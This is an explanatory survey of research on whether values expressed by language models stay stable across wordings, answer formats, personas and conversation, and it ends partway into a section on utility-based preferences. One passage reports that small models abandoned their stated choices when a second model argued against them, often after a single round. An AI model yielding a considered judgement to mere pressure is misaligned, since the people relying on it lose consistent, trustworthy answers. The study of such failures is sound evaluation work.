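# How stable are the values a prompt gives a language model? Evidence across wordings, roles and long conversations

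## What is a prompted value, and how is its stability measured?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment from all the text before it. Companies that build products on these models put instructions before every conversation, and those instructions may include a value prompt, a line that sets which value takes priority when two conflict. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether the values a model expresses remain stable. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) described *Stick to your Role!* as the first such study they knew of, and they took their measures from psychology.

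For example, a company that sells mountain walks might run an assistant on its website. In the assistant's standing instructions, the developer has told it to favour a customer's judgement when that conflicts with the customer's safety. Three customers then bring it the same dilemma. Each wants to walk an exposed ridge alone, but their family would rather they joined the guided group.

Ruth asks whether it would be stupid to go by herself. For her, the value held if she gets the same advice as a customer who asked in neutral words whether to go alone or with the group. The word "stupid" changes nothing about the ridge. (One could object that it betrays a doubt, and that an assistant which respects her judgement ought to pick up on it. Even the easy case is a little soft.)

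Piet asks the assistant to play a mountain-rescue volunteer with thirty years of call-outs, and puts his question to the volunteer. A sensible test of whether the value holds in this role is to run the same role-play on the same model with and without the value prompt and compare the answers. If the value holds, the volunteer will leave the decision to Piet more readily with the prompt than without it, however many dangers he lists. His advice doesn't have to match what the assistant says outside the role, because a realistic volunteer would warn a lone walker about the weather.

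Dev chats for forty messages about trains, boots and sandwiches before he asks about the ridge. The prompted value has held if he gets the advice he would have got in his first message, unless something in those forty messages is a reason for different advice. The sandwiches aren't, but if he mentioned around message twelve that he fainted twice last month, the assistant should bring it up. An assistant that kept quiet about the fainting would be following its instruction to the letter but failing Dev.

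### Where an expressed value comes from

These customers can observe a model's expressed values. An expressed value is a priority, such as security or self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself), that shows in what a model says or chooses. The term doesn't imply anything about the model's internal workings. Researchers infer expressed values from questionnaire ratings, from the priorities a piece of advice favours, or from decisions inside a story. Kovač and colleagues, for example, had models play Tolkien characters who meet a beggar and decide how many silver coins to give. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal numbers which values a stretch of conversation leans towards. These kinds of evidence may disagree. For Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, one of the steadiest models in the 2024 experiments,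 the correlation between a character's benevolence score and its donations stayed below 0.3.

The system prompt is the developer's set of instructions, which the model reads before the user's first message. It is part of the same stream of text as the user's messages, with a marker to show that the developer wrote it. The model follows it only because training has taught it to give such text weight. Some models have no separate place for a system prompt. For the instruction-tuned Mistral and Mixtral models, Kovač and colleagues had to put their instruction in a user message and write the model's acknowledgement by hand.

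A persona is a role that a prompt tells the model to play. The prompt can be a single line ("You are Gandalf from J. R. R. Tolkien's Middle-earth legendarium") or a description of an invented person. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) uses a hundred such descriptions from an existing collection. A persona implies values without naming them, so a prompt that tells a model to play Sauron doesn't have to say that he prizes power. This makes a persona less precise than a value prompt, and it means the two can conflict, as they do in Piet's conversation.

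In pre-training, a language model learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Post-training then turns it into an assistant by training it on example conversations and on judgements about which of two answers people prefer. This gives the model a default manner and default priorities. Its baseline bias is the side of a value trade-off it favours when nobody steers it. In the scenarios of Liscio and colleagues, Qwen3-14B and two Llama 3.1 models all favoured self-direction over security without steering, so the walking company's prompt would push these models in the direction they already lean. Ruth's advice might therefore come entirely from the prompt or entirely from the baseline, and only a run without the prompt, or with the opposite prompt, can separate the two.

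A developer who wants a model to prioritise something other than its default has three main ways to do this. Prompting describes the value in the text the model reads, and the model continues from it as it would from any other text. While the model writes, activation steering adds a computed direction to its internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, without changing its weights. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples that display the value, which changes its weights or adds small trainable weights to them. A developer can change a prompt or a steering direction between requests. Liscio and colleagues point out that fine-tuning instead fixes the value profile at training time, which they consider a drawback because they hold that the right value depends on the user and the situation.

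### Two questionnaires

To show that a value shifted, researchers need a list of values it could shift among. Many of the experiments use the list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorted basic human values into ten types by the motive behind each. He arranged the types in a circle, so that neighbours share a motive and opposites conflict. One axis of the circle runs between openness to change and conservation, and the other between self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

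| Value | What a person who holds it prizes | Part of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | openness to change |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty, challenge | openness to change |
| Hedonism | pleasure for oneself | between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | success by society's standards | self-enhancement |
| Power | status, and control over people and resources | self-enhancement |
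| Security | safety and stability for society, relationships and self | conservation |
| Conformity | restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | conservation |
| Tradition | the customs of one's culture or religion | conservation |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to | self-transcendence |
| Universalism | tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | self-transcendence |

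The walking company's dilemma sits on the first axis, between self-direction and security. Schwartz and several co-authors later split the ten values into nineteen, and some experiments use the longer list. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) draws on findings from 82 countries as evidence that the scheme describes people. Individuals in those data differ a good deal in their priorities, but on average most groups rank the values in a similar order.

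The standard survey for these values is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). The usual version has 40 short portraits, though *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments* also includes a 21-item version, which the European Social Survey uses. One portrait describes a man who thinks it is important to live in secure surroundings and avoids anything that might endanger his safety. The respondent rates how much this person is like them on a six-step scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The scorer then subtracts the respondent's average rating from each answer. Without this step, the survey would measure a tendency to give high ratings as much as values, because a respondent who marks "very much like me" 40 times has expressed no priority. After the subtraction, a value scores high only if the respondent rated it above their own average.

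Kovač and colleagues give a model the survey after it has chatted with a second copy of itself that plays a human user. They present each of the forty portraits as the user's next message, with the six options in random order, and take the most probable option letter as the answer. They use a separate continuation of the same chat for each portrait, so that no answer can influence another.

Costa and colleagues use a different instrument, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. It is based on a theory in social psychology that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns, or foundations, and it covers five of them: harm and care, fairness and reciprocity, loyalty to the in-group, respect for authority, and purity or sanctity. For fifteen of the thirty items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to deciding what is right or wrong. For the other fifteen, they rate how far they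 agree with a moral statement. All ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 5, and the score for each foundation is the average of its items.

Moral-foundations scoring, unlike PVQ scoring, does not subtract the respondent's own mean. If a persona makes a model rate everything one point higher, all five moral-foundations scores rise by a point, while the ten PVQ scores stay the same. A shift in a moral-foundations score can therefore reflect a general readiness to agree, with no change in what the model prioritizes.

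Psychologists built both questionnaires for people. Kovač and colleagues spell out the assumption behind them, which is that a random conversation beforehand should not much affect the answers. A chat about grammar, for example, would change few people's views on tradition. This assumption needs to be tested for language models.

### Three reasons why an answer changes

A model's answers to an identically worded question may differ by chance alone. The model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely fragments; near zero, it almost always picks the most likely one. The remaining variation in answers is called sampling noise. Costa and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.1 and still asked every persona each question ten times to measure this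 noise.

Unwanted sensitivity is a systematic shift caused by something that should make no difference, such as a synonym, the order of the answer options or a chat on an unrelated topic. Kovač and colleagues open their conversations with one of five messages that have no bearing on whether the respondent values tradition above power. The messages include a sentence to correct, a request for a joke and the chess move "1. e4".

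Wanted sensitivity is a shift in a model's values that should happen because the role or situation gives a reason for it. A model playing Gandalf should answer a values survey differently from one playing Sauron. The deployment context, meaning the task a model is doing when it makes a value-laden choice, can also justify a shift. For example, a news article and a wedding speech call for different degrees of loyalty to the people in them.

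Whether a shift in values is wanted depends on what the assistant is for, so it can't be determined by statistics alone. Kovač and colleagues give two examples. A developer who worries about misuse may want an assistant whose values stay the same when a user tells it to be someone else. A researcher who simulates a population of different people needs the values to change with each persona. Statistics can help distinguish both kinds of shift from chance variation, but only if each question is asked repeatedly. If an experimenter tries two wordings once each and gets a 4 and a 3, the difference could be due to chance.

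A value that nothing can change is also a failure. An assistant with a perfectly rigid preference for the customer's judgement would give Dev the same advice before and after he mentions his fainting, and would give it to a customer who is plainly drunk. Most value prompts favour one of two things worth wanting, which is why Liscio and colleagues treat both ends of their trade-offs as legitimate. On questionnaires, a model that marks every PVQ portrait "like me", whatever anyone says to it, is perfectly consistent but shows no priorities, because subtracting its average answer leaves all ten value scores at zero.

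### Stability as a correlation between orderings

Psychologists have two established ways of measuring whether values last, and both compare orderings. Rank-order stability measures whether people keep their order on a single value over time, for example whether Jack, who prizes tradition more than Jane does this year, still does in five years. Ipsative stability measures whether a single person's values keep their order over time, for example whether Jack still prizes tradition more than benevolence. To apply these measures to language models, Kovač and colleagues replace the two points in time with two contexts, such as a chat about chess and a chat about poetry, and the people with personas.

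Both measures use Spearman's rank correlation, as Kovač and colleagues specify in the version that PLOS ONE published. With n things to rank, no ties, and d for the difference between a thing's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation between two orders is 1 when they match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Suppose a model ranks four values after a chat about jokes: benevolence 1, security 2, tradition 3, power 4. After a chat about chess, the ranks are 2, 1, 3, 4. The differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares sum to 2, so the ipsative stability for this pair of contexts is ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Rank-order stability applies the same formula to the ranks of personas, ordered by their scores on one value, such as benevolence. Kovač and colleagues use five topics, which make ten pairs of contexts, and average over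 the pairs. For rank-order stability, they also average over the ten values.

How much stability a rank correlation of 0.8 indicates depends on the number of values ranked. With four values, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. With all ten Schwartz values, the same swap lowers it by only about 0.01. The top value of ten can fall to sixth place, with the five below it each moving up one, and the correlation is still 0.82. That may be acceptable to someone studying a person's whole outlook, but it is a bad result for a developer whose prompt named one value and asked for it to come first. Zero is also too low a baseline, because most groups of people rank the ten values in much the same order on average. The profiles of two strangers will therefore tend to correlate somewhat, and so, probably, will two profiles from a model that learned from human writing.

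For comparison, Kovač and colleagues cite a study that followed 20-year-olds for eight years, in which rank-order stability was 0.66 and ipsative stability was 0.59.

Ipsative and rank-order stability can diverge, and in persona experiments they sometimes do. Suppose a model plays Gandalf and Sauron, and over long conversations both characters drift toward the same mild, helpful values. Each character now ranks his values the same way whatever the topic, so ipsative stability is high. But the two characters barely differ, so small random variations decide their order on any one value, and rank-order stability collapses. Someone who looked only at ipsative stability would report a stable model and miss that it had stopped playing its roles. Neither measure would change if every character's benevolence fell by the same amount, as long as each character still ranked his values in the same order.

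The cause of a low correlation is also unclear. Taking the most probable letter removes random sampling from the answer, but not from the preceding chat, which the two copies of the model generate anew on each run. Some of the apparent effect of the topic may therefore come from the particular chat.

### Robustness and susceptibility

Costa and colleagues built their measures to pull chance and role apart. For each persona and each question they have ten ratings, and from these they take a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation shows how much the answer wobbles when nothing has changed. Averaged over all personas and all thirty questions, and turned upside down so that a steadier model scores higher, it gives moral robustness:

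R = 1 / (average standard deviation within a persona)

For moral susceptibility they go back to the means. On each question they compute the standard deviation of the persona means, which is large if the personas answer differently from one another, and then average over the questions:

S = average, over questions, of the spread of the persona means

One question and two personas are enough to see it work. Persona A answers 4, 4, 5, 3 and persona B answers 1, 1, 1, 1. The mean for A is 4, the squared deviations add up to 2, and dividing by one less than the number of answers gives 0.667, whose square root is 0.816. B never wavers, so its standard deviation is 0. The average of the two is 0.408, and R = 1/0.408, or about 2.45. For S, the persona means are 4 and 1. Their midpoint is 2.5, each lies 1.5 away from it, and S is 1.5. (Here the formula divides by the full number of personas.)

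The reciprocal of R gives the scatter of answers in points. An R of 2.45 means that answers scatter by about 0.4 of a point on a scale of 0 to 5. The fifteen models in the experiment had R values from about 3.3 to about 108, and the highest value means a scatter of less than a hundredth of a point. S is the typical distance in points between one persona's answer and the average persona's.

The full experiment has a hundred personas and thirty questions, which at ten repeats comes to 30,000 requests per model. Where a provider reveals the model's probabilities for the next fragment of text, Costa and colleagues can skip the repeats. They instruct the model to begin with a digit from 0 to 5, then compute the mean and standard deviation from the probability of each digit. Probabilities of a quarter for 3, a half for 4 and a quarter for 5 give a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.71. They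 can also use the probabilities to calculate results at other temperatures. R falls quickly as the temperature rises, and it grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, because a model that always picks its most likely answer gives the same score every time. Two values of R are therefore comparable only at the same temperature, while S changes much less with temperature.

Besides its use in R, the within-persona scatter determines how small a difference an experiment can detect. Persona A's mean of 4 comes from four answers, so its standard error is 0.816 divided by the square root of four, or about 0.4. If persona A averaged 3.5 on a reworded question, the half-point gap would be about as large as the error, so it would be weak evidence of sensitivity to wording.

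Moral robustness and susceptibility both measure less than their names suggest. Moral robustness measures only how consistent a model's answers are when the exact same question is repeated. Costa and colleagues keep the wording fixed and ask each question with no prior conversation, so a model could score above 100 and still reverse its answer when someone rephrases the question. They suspect that post-training largely determines how high a model scores. Susceptibility measures how far the answers move between personas, but not whether they move in the right direction, so S would be the same if the nurse and the mercenary swapped answers.

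## Does rewording the question or changing the answer format change the value?

Rewording the question or changing the answer format often changes the value, and the effect ranges from none to a complete reversal. The worst cases come from small models answering on rating scales with many points, though GPT-4o and other large models shift too. Most of the experiments use models with no value prompt, so they show how stable the default answers are. The walking company instead needs to know whether its instruction still works however Ruth words her question. The experiments are still relevant to the company, because any test of its prompt will use the same kinds of question and have the same errors.

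The first warnings that format and wording matter came from tests of models that are now old. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, gave the PVQ to gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, as a chat message, a configuration file, Python code, C++ code and LaTeX, a typesetting language. All ten Schwartz values shifted significantly with the format. The model scored lower on benevolence, universalism and self-direction in C++ than in chat. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined the Political Compass Test, 62 statements that place a person on an economic and a social axis. Most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the test's answers. Models answered differently when they were not forced to choose. Their answers also changed with how they were forced, with paraphrasing,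 and when they answered in open-ended text. Later work has confirmed the effects of format and open-ended answers on newer models, but has found that larger models withstand paraphrasing better than those early results suggested.

### Paraphrase

Much of that revision comes from *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* by Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024). They had GPT-4 write questions on more than 300 topics, from Thanksgiving to euthanasia, with several paraphrases of each. Of 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics, they removed three that changed the meaning. They put the questions to eight chat models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, and measured how much the probabilities of "supports" and "opposes" changed between paraphrases. Their measure is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and about 0.46 if a model switches completely from one stance to the other.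 The large models were at least as consistent as the human participants, and all models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics.

Small models tested on a finer scale did much worse. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested GLM4-9B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have 7 to 9 billion weights. They used the PVQ and 1,613 short scenarios that offer two actions, each serving a different Schwartz value. In one, a boy plays computer games instead of doing his homework, and his parents can talk it through with him (benevolence) or lay down a rule (conformity). They made five paraphrases of every item, added versions with typing errors and altered answer options, and asked everything ten times.

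Mistral-7B never changed a PVQ answer in ten identical repeats, but after small changes to the prompt it kept its original answer only 20.5% of the time, compared with about 17% for random picks from six options. The robustness measure of Costa and colleagues would not detect this at all. The 20.5% figure is strict because it counts a move from "like me" to "somewhat like me" the same as a move to "not like me at all". The models generally kept their choices more often in the two-way scenarios. The paraphrases seem fair, because three undergraduates who answered both versions gave the same answer 95% of the time on the PVQ and 91% on a sample of the scenarios.

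### The order of options and questions

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that reversing the order of the answer options or switching between numeric and written answers often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation among the average opinions of fifteen countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). They tested five large models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large) on 180 questions with four-point scales from international opinion surveys. One comparison listed the options from most to least or from least to most. Another had the model answer with a number ("2") or with the words of the option ("Rather important"). They set the temperature to zero and averaged three runs.

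In Llama-3-8B, the order of the options can produce an apparent value. When Du and colleagues swapped the contents of the two options, the model kept its original choice of value in only 33% of scenarios and its original choice of action in 36%, whereas random choice would give 50%. Changing only the labels, from letters to numbers or back, left about 87% of choices unchanged. The model favoured the second option, so many of its apparent choices of benevolence or conformity reflected option order. Moore and colleagues, however, had found no such bias in a Llama 3 model of the same size. This may be because they read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, whereas Du and colleagues asked for a sentence with a choice, a confidence score and a reason.

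The largest experiment on question order measures personality, not values. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested 25 open models with one billion to almost 700 billion weights. It used the Big Five Inventory, which covers traits such as agreeableness, and the Short Dark Triad, which covers manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. Each model rated the items from 1 to 5, one after another in a single conversation, in 250 random orders. The temperature was zero, so the variation in ratings came from the order.

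Larger models varied less, but even above 400 billion weights, the standard deviation of the answers to a question exceeded 0.3. This variation is modest, since a model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 3 the tenth time has a standard deviation of 0.3. Tosato and colleagues note that some of the improvement with size may be an artifact of the answer scale. The larger models gave more extreme trait scores, often outside the usual human range, and an answer near the end of a scale has less room to move.

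Question order can matter here only because each question follows the earlier questions and answers in the same conversation. Kovač and colleagues avoided this source of variation in 2024 by using separate continuations. When Tosato and colleagues paraphrased the questions as well as reordering them, variation rose significantly only in the four models with at least 50 billion weights. Paraphrase may have added little in the smaller models because their answers already varied a great deal with order alone, which could explain why this result looks like the reverse of what Moore and colleagues found.

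### Scales, neutral options and reasons

Khan and colleagues also tested whether models' values show up in a decision. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated 100 pairs of letters on each of six cultural dimensions. The researchers then varied how they asked for the ratings.

| What they varied | Effect size across the six dimensions |
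|---|---|
| Scale of 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.031 to 0.088 |
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 0.025 to 0.168 |
| Model's role: hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 0.064 to 0.367 |
| Rating at once or giving reasons first | 0.015 to 0.770 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the formulas for two-way and three-way comparisons differ. The number of points on the scale mattered least. Asking for reasons hardly affected the ratings for power distance (acceptance of hierarchy), but it shifted the ratings for long-term versus short-term orientation more than any other change. Khan and colleagues regard the three roles as trivial variations that should not produce different views of a letter. That is debatable, since a career coach and a hiring manager want different things from a letter.

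Tosato and colleagues found that, in most cases, answers from GPT-OSS, Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models varied more between runs when the model reasoned first or reasoned at greater length. In the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models, the probability of the individual answers generally rose at the same time. Tosato and colleagues suggest that the model writes a different justification on each run and then gives the answer that this justification supports.

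Whether a scale has a neutral midpoint can matter more than how many points it has. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in one country or another, and concluded that the model valued lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues later repeated the comparison for eleven countries. GPT-4o again preferred some countries to others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but when given a five-point scale with a "no preference" option, it chose that option every time.

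Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced choice produced the ranking. But training may have made "no preference" the safe thing to say, and the forced choice may bring out a leaning that would matter whenever the model had to act. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Pairwise choice, which some researchers propose as a remedy for unstable ratings, has the same problem.

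### Choosing an option or writing an answer

People rarely ask an assistant for a number from 1 to 6, so Du and colleagues had their four models write roughly five sentences on each item, ten times, beginning with "In my view". Another model, DeepSeek-R1, classified each text as for, against, neutral or without a stance. All figures in the table are shares of questions.

| Model | PVQ option changed within ten repeats | Scenario action changed within ten repeats | Same PVQ stance in all ten free texts | Usual free-text stance matched the PVQ option |
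|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 57.5% | 10% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 23% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 10% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% | 38% | 20% |

Mistral-7B always chose the same option, but its ten texts all took the same stance on only a tenth of the PVQ portraits. The other models also wrote one thing and chose another on most portraits. Free text and choice agreed more often on the scenarios, matching on 57% to 69% of them. Some of the failures occurred because the models repeated the prompt and took no side, which they did often, particularly in the scenarios.

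GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every PVQ item and never on a scenario. This difference may reflect the number of answer options rather than greater stability when the model makes decisions than when it describes itself. Du and colleagues expanded the scenario options from two to six by adding weaker preferences, neutrality and a refusal to take sides. GLM4-9B's flip rate on actions (the share of questions on which its answer changed within ten repeats) rose from 0% to 57.6%. Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 27% to 18.7%, so extra options do not always make answers less stable.

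In a third task, a second copy of the same model argued against the first copy's answer for up to nine rounds. Llama-3-8B gave up its choice after a single round in 91.9% of scenarios, while Mistral-7B held out most often. The models' reported confidence was a poor guide to how steady their answers were, with correlations between −0.36 and 0.30, so a model that reports being 90% sure may well choose differently on the next run.

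The length of the answer matters, as well as how freely the model can answer. Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short decisions with long answers in five model families: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and OLMo 7B. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions labelled with values from a list of 301. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosing it is labelled with values including honesty and courage, and staying silent with privacy and independence.

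In the short form, the model picks an action in each dilemma. TrueSkill, an algorithm designed to rate players in team games, then rates the values by treating each value as a player and each action as a team. Privacy, for example, gains points when the model picks the action it is grouped with. Because privacy is grouped with different values in different dilemmas, the algorithm can gradually separate its contribution from theirs. In the long form, the model writes 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflect its preferred values. GPT-4o labels the values in each argument, and a value scores higher the earlier it first appears. If privacy first appears in the second of five arguments in one answer and in the first of five in another, its positions are 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.3, which is made negative so that earlier positions score higher, giving a preference score of −0.3.

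Scores from short and long answers correlated only weakly at every length. Long answers were also inconsistent with one another, since lists of 10 and 20 arguments matched fairly well but neither matched lists of 5. Post-training modestly improved the agreement between short and long answers. Everyday dilemmas gave steadier results than 63 opinion questions on subjects such as crime and automation.

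A weak correlation between short and long answers doesn't show that they express different values, because two noisy measurements correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing. Nair and Wang checked for noise by drawing ten long answers to each prompt and correlating the resulting scores. These correlations were also weak for OLMo 7B, so noise alone may explain its weak correlation between short and long answers. Nair and Wang also found a gain from post-training, whereas Moore and colleagues found that base models, which have had no post-training, were more consistent than their chat versions. These findings may be compatible because the two measures differ. A base model that spread its probability evenly over the options for every question would score as perfectly consistent on Moore and colleagues' measure without expressing any opinion.

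### The language of the prompt

There is less evidence on language. Moore and colleagues translated their questions between English, Chinese, German and Japanese and found the models relatively consistent across translations. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested whether a model comes closer to the opinions of a country when it answers in that country's language. Four small models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B) answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech. Matching the language to the country was only weakly related to how close the answers came. So translating a prompt should not change a large model's broad stance, but neither study tested whether a value prompt in English holds when the customer writes in Czech.

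### Noise against signal

These experiments report shifts in different units, so it is hard to say when a shift is too large to ignore. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) propose a standard for judging this. They used the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries on two axes based on ten survey questions. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, the other from traditional to secular-rational values. Researchers have placed language models on this map to see which countries they resemble. Nguyen and Ahmad asked whether twelve models' answers were stable enough for this.

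For each model and question they estimated two kinds of noise. The seed term, σ_seed, is the standard deviation of the answers when the same prompt runs ten times with different random seeds. The prompt term, σ_prompt, is the standard deviation over thirty system prompts, which combine three tones (neutral, friendly, combative) with ten ways of telling the model to answer as an ordinary human being. The signal, σ_culture, is the standard deviation between the models' average answers to the question. The noise-to-signal ratio is

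NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point scale vary by 0.4 between seeds and by 0.8 between prompts, while the twelve models' averages differ by 1.5. The ratio of noise to the difference between models is (0.4 + 0.8)/1.5 = 0.8, so the model's position is slightly distinguishable from its own noise. If the ratio is above 1.0, the noise is larger than the differences between models.

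The ratio exceeded 1.0 on 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that produced usable answers, or 42%, and exceeded 2.0 on 14. The highest ratio was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, on whether abortion is justifiable. Larger models were not always more stable. GPT-4o exceeded 1.0 on six of ten questions and GPT-4o-mini on two, while Yi-6B did so on nine and the small Qwen2.5-3B on none. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

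The ratio's denominator depends on the other models in the panel. If the twelve averages in the example differed by 0.6 instead of 1.5, the same model with the same noise would score 2.0. A high ratio can therefore mean that a model is erratic or that all the models roughly agree. A model's answers can also change often when the typical ratio is low. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the typical ratio was 0.57, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its reference answer under 25 of the 29 other prompts. The reference answer came from the first neutral prompt, so part of that figure may come from one unusual answer there. Nguyen and Ahmad's formula adds the two noise terms, which ignores that independent errors partly cancel, so 42% is towards the high end of what their data support.

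Nguyen and Ahmad excluded refusals from the ratio because coding them as zero variation would have made them the steadiest answers in the study. Llama3.1-8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all thirty prompts, and AceGPT-7B declined the one on national pride. The researchers had earlier tried to avoid a refusal from AceGPT-7B by asking about "the role of God" instead of using the survey's wording, "How important is God". That small change raised the typical ratio for the question from 0.95 to 1.45 and made it the least reliable of the ten.

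### The same answers, scored differently

Even with the wording fixed, the researcher chooses how to get answers from the model and how to compare them with people's. Libovický varied both. One common score is the mean squared difference between the model's average answer and a country's average answer to each question, with all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On this score the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart.

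When Mistral 7B reasoned first and its answers were sampled at random in the usual way, it was 0.022 from the American average, about the distance between two Western countries. With the same prompt and greedy decoding (in effect, a temperature of zero), it was 0.188 away, further than Iran is. Greedy decoding gives one fixed answer per question, like a single respondent, and Libovický compared that answer with the mean of about 2,600 people. Stable estimates took about 100 sampled runs, but most of the earlier studies Libovický surveyed used between one and ten.

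A model can also match people's average answers while the relationships between its answers differ from those in people's. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický computed such correlations for every pair of questions, across people and across runs of each model, and measured the distance between the two sets. Human populations differed from one another by 0.64 to 0.95, and models differed from humans by 1.1 to 2.1. In its best-scoring set-up, Mistral 7B looks like a close match for American opinion on averages alone, but its distance was 1.62, and its answers were more strongly correlated with one another than people's are.

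### Unstable values or a bad questionnaire?

This instability has two obvious explanations. Either the models have no steady priorities and the questionnaires correctly show this, or their priorities are steady enough but questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people cannot measure them. The two explanations predict different results, and some of the experiments provide evidence about those predictions.

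If a model's answers vary because the questions are about human life, questions written for a model should give steadier answers. Tosato and colleagues rewrote their items this way, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. The answers varied just as much as before. This is fair evidence against that explanation, but the new items kept the five-point ratings, so the rating format could still cause the variation.

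Removing the ratings mostly did not make answers more consistent. Free text was less consistent than multiple choice for Mistral-7B on the PVQ and for all four of Du and colleagues' models on the scenarios. In Nair and Wang's experiment, which used no questionnaire, long answers disagreed with one another. Both results come from models with seven to nine billion weights, and both relied on a second model to interpret the text, which adds errors. Still, they suggest that small models are unsteady whatever the form of the question.

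Other findings are evidence against the questionnaires. A preference for whichever option comes second is a measurement fault, not a value. So is a ranking of nationalities that vanishes when the model may decline to rank, or a shift in a model's position from near Britain to beyond Iran because of a decoding setting. People also do about as well or as badly as models on some of these tests. Large models were as consistent as humans across paraphrases in Moore and colleagues' data. Khan and colleagues tried to infer a country's overall cultural profile from one or two of six dimensions. This worked little better than chance, both for real survey data and for models answering as residents of those countries.

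The two explanations fit together better if we separate the side a model takes from how strongly it takes it. Larger models often stay on one side of an issue while the strength of their position varies. Moore and colleagues measured support against opposition and found consistency. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place landed in the self-expressive half of the map under neutral prompts, even though their exact coordinates were unreliable. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test on similar grounds, citing 2024 work by Rozado in which models' political biases kept their direction across questionnaires. A value prompt usually asks for a side, such as judgement over safety in the walking company's case, so this is mildly good news for developers who use large models. It is little help to those using Llama-3-8B, which changed its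 choice between two actions in 29% of scenarios even when the prompt stayed the same.

Kovač and colleagues (2023) offer a third explanation, arguing that a language model resembles a superposition of many perspectives and that every prompt, including the format of a questionnaire, calls up one of them. If so, even a better questionnaire would have no underlying score to recover, and the useful test would be one that resembles the model's actual job. Their later finding that a character's benevolence score barely predicted its donations fits this view.

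Khan and colleagues come closest to testing whether wording matters in prompts meant to set a model's values. They told the five models to answer as people from each of fifteen countries would, first with an instruction adapted from earlier research and then with a prompt that software had optimised on example answers. With the first, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. With the second, they were 1.94 times as far. Part of both gaps may come from averaging, because averages over many respondents lie closer to each other than a single respondent's answers lie to any of them. The difference between the prompts is harder to explain this way, since both were tested on the same fifteen countries.

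## Do consistent choices show a fixed set of values underneath?

A model whose ratings vary might still have stable priorities that show when it must choose one thing over another. The best evidence for this is in *Utility Engineering* (2025), where Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes. Giving each outcome a single score was enough to predict most of the larger models' choices, and they concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues gave five models similar choices in the middle of a task, such as writing a news article, and many of the preferences changed.

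The disagreement matters for value prompts because a developer can measure a model's baseline bias once, and write the prompt to account for it, if the model has one value system. If the bias changes with the task, the developer has to measure it in the task the prompt is for.

### Turning choices into utilities

The outcomes are short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Mazeika and colleagues showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it preferred, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and used the share of answers favoring an outcome to measure the strength of the preference. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. They asked about 8,965 of these, using software that picked mostly pairs where the preference still looked close.

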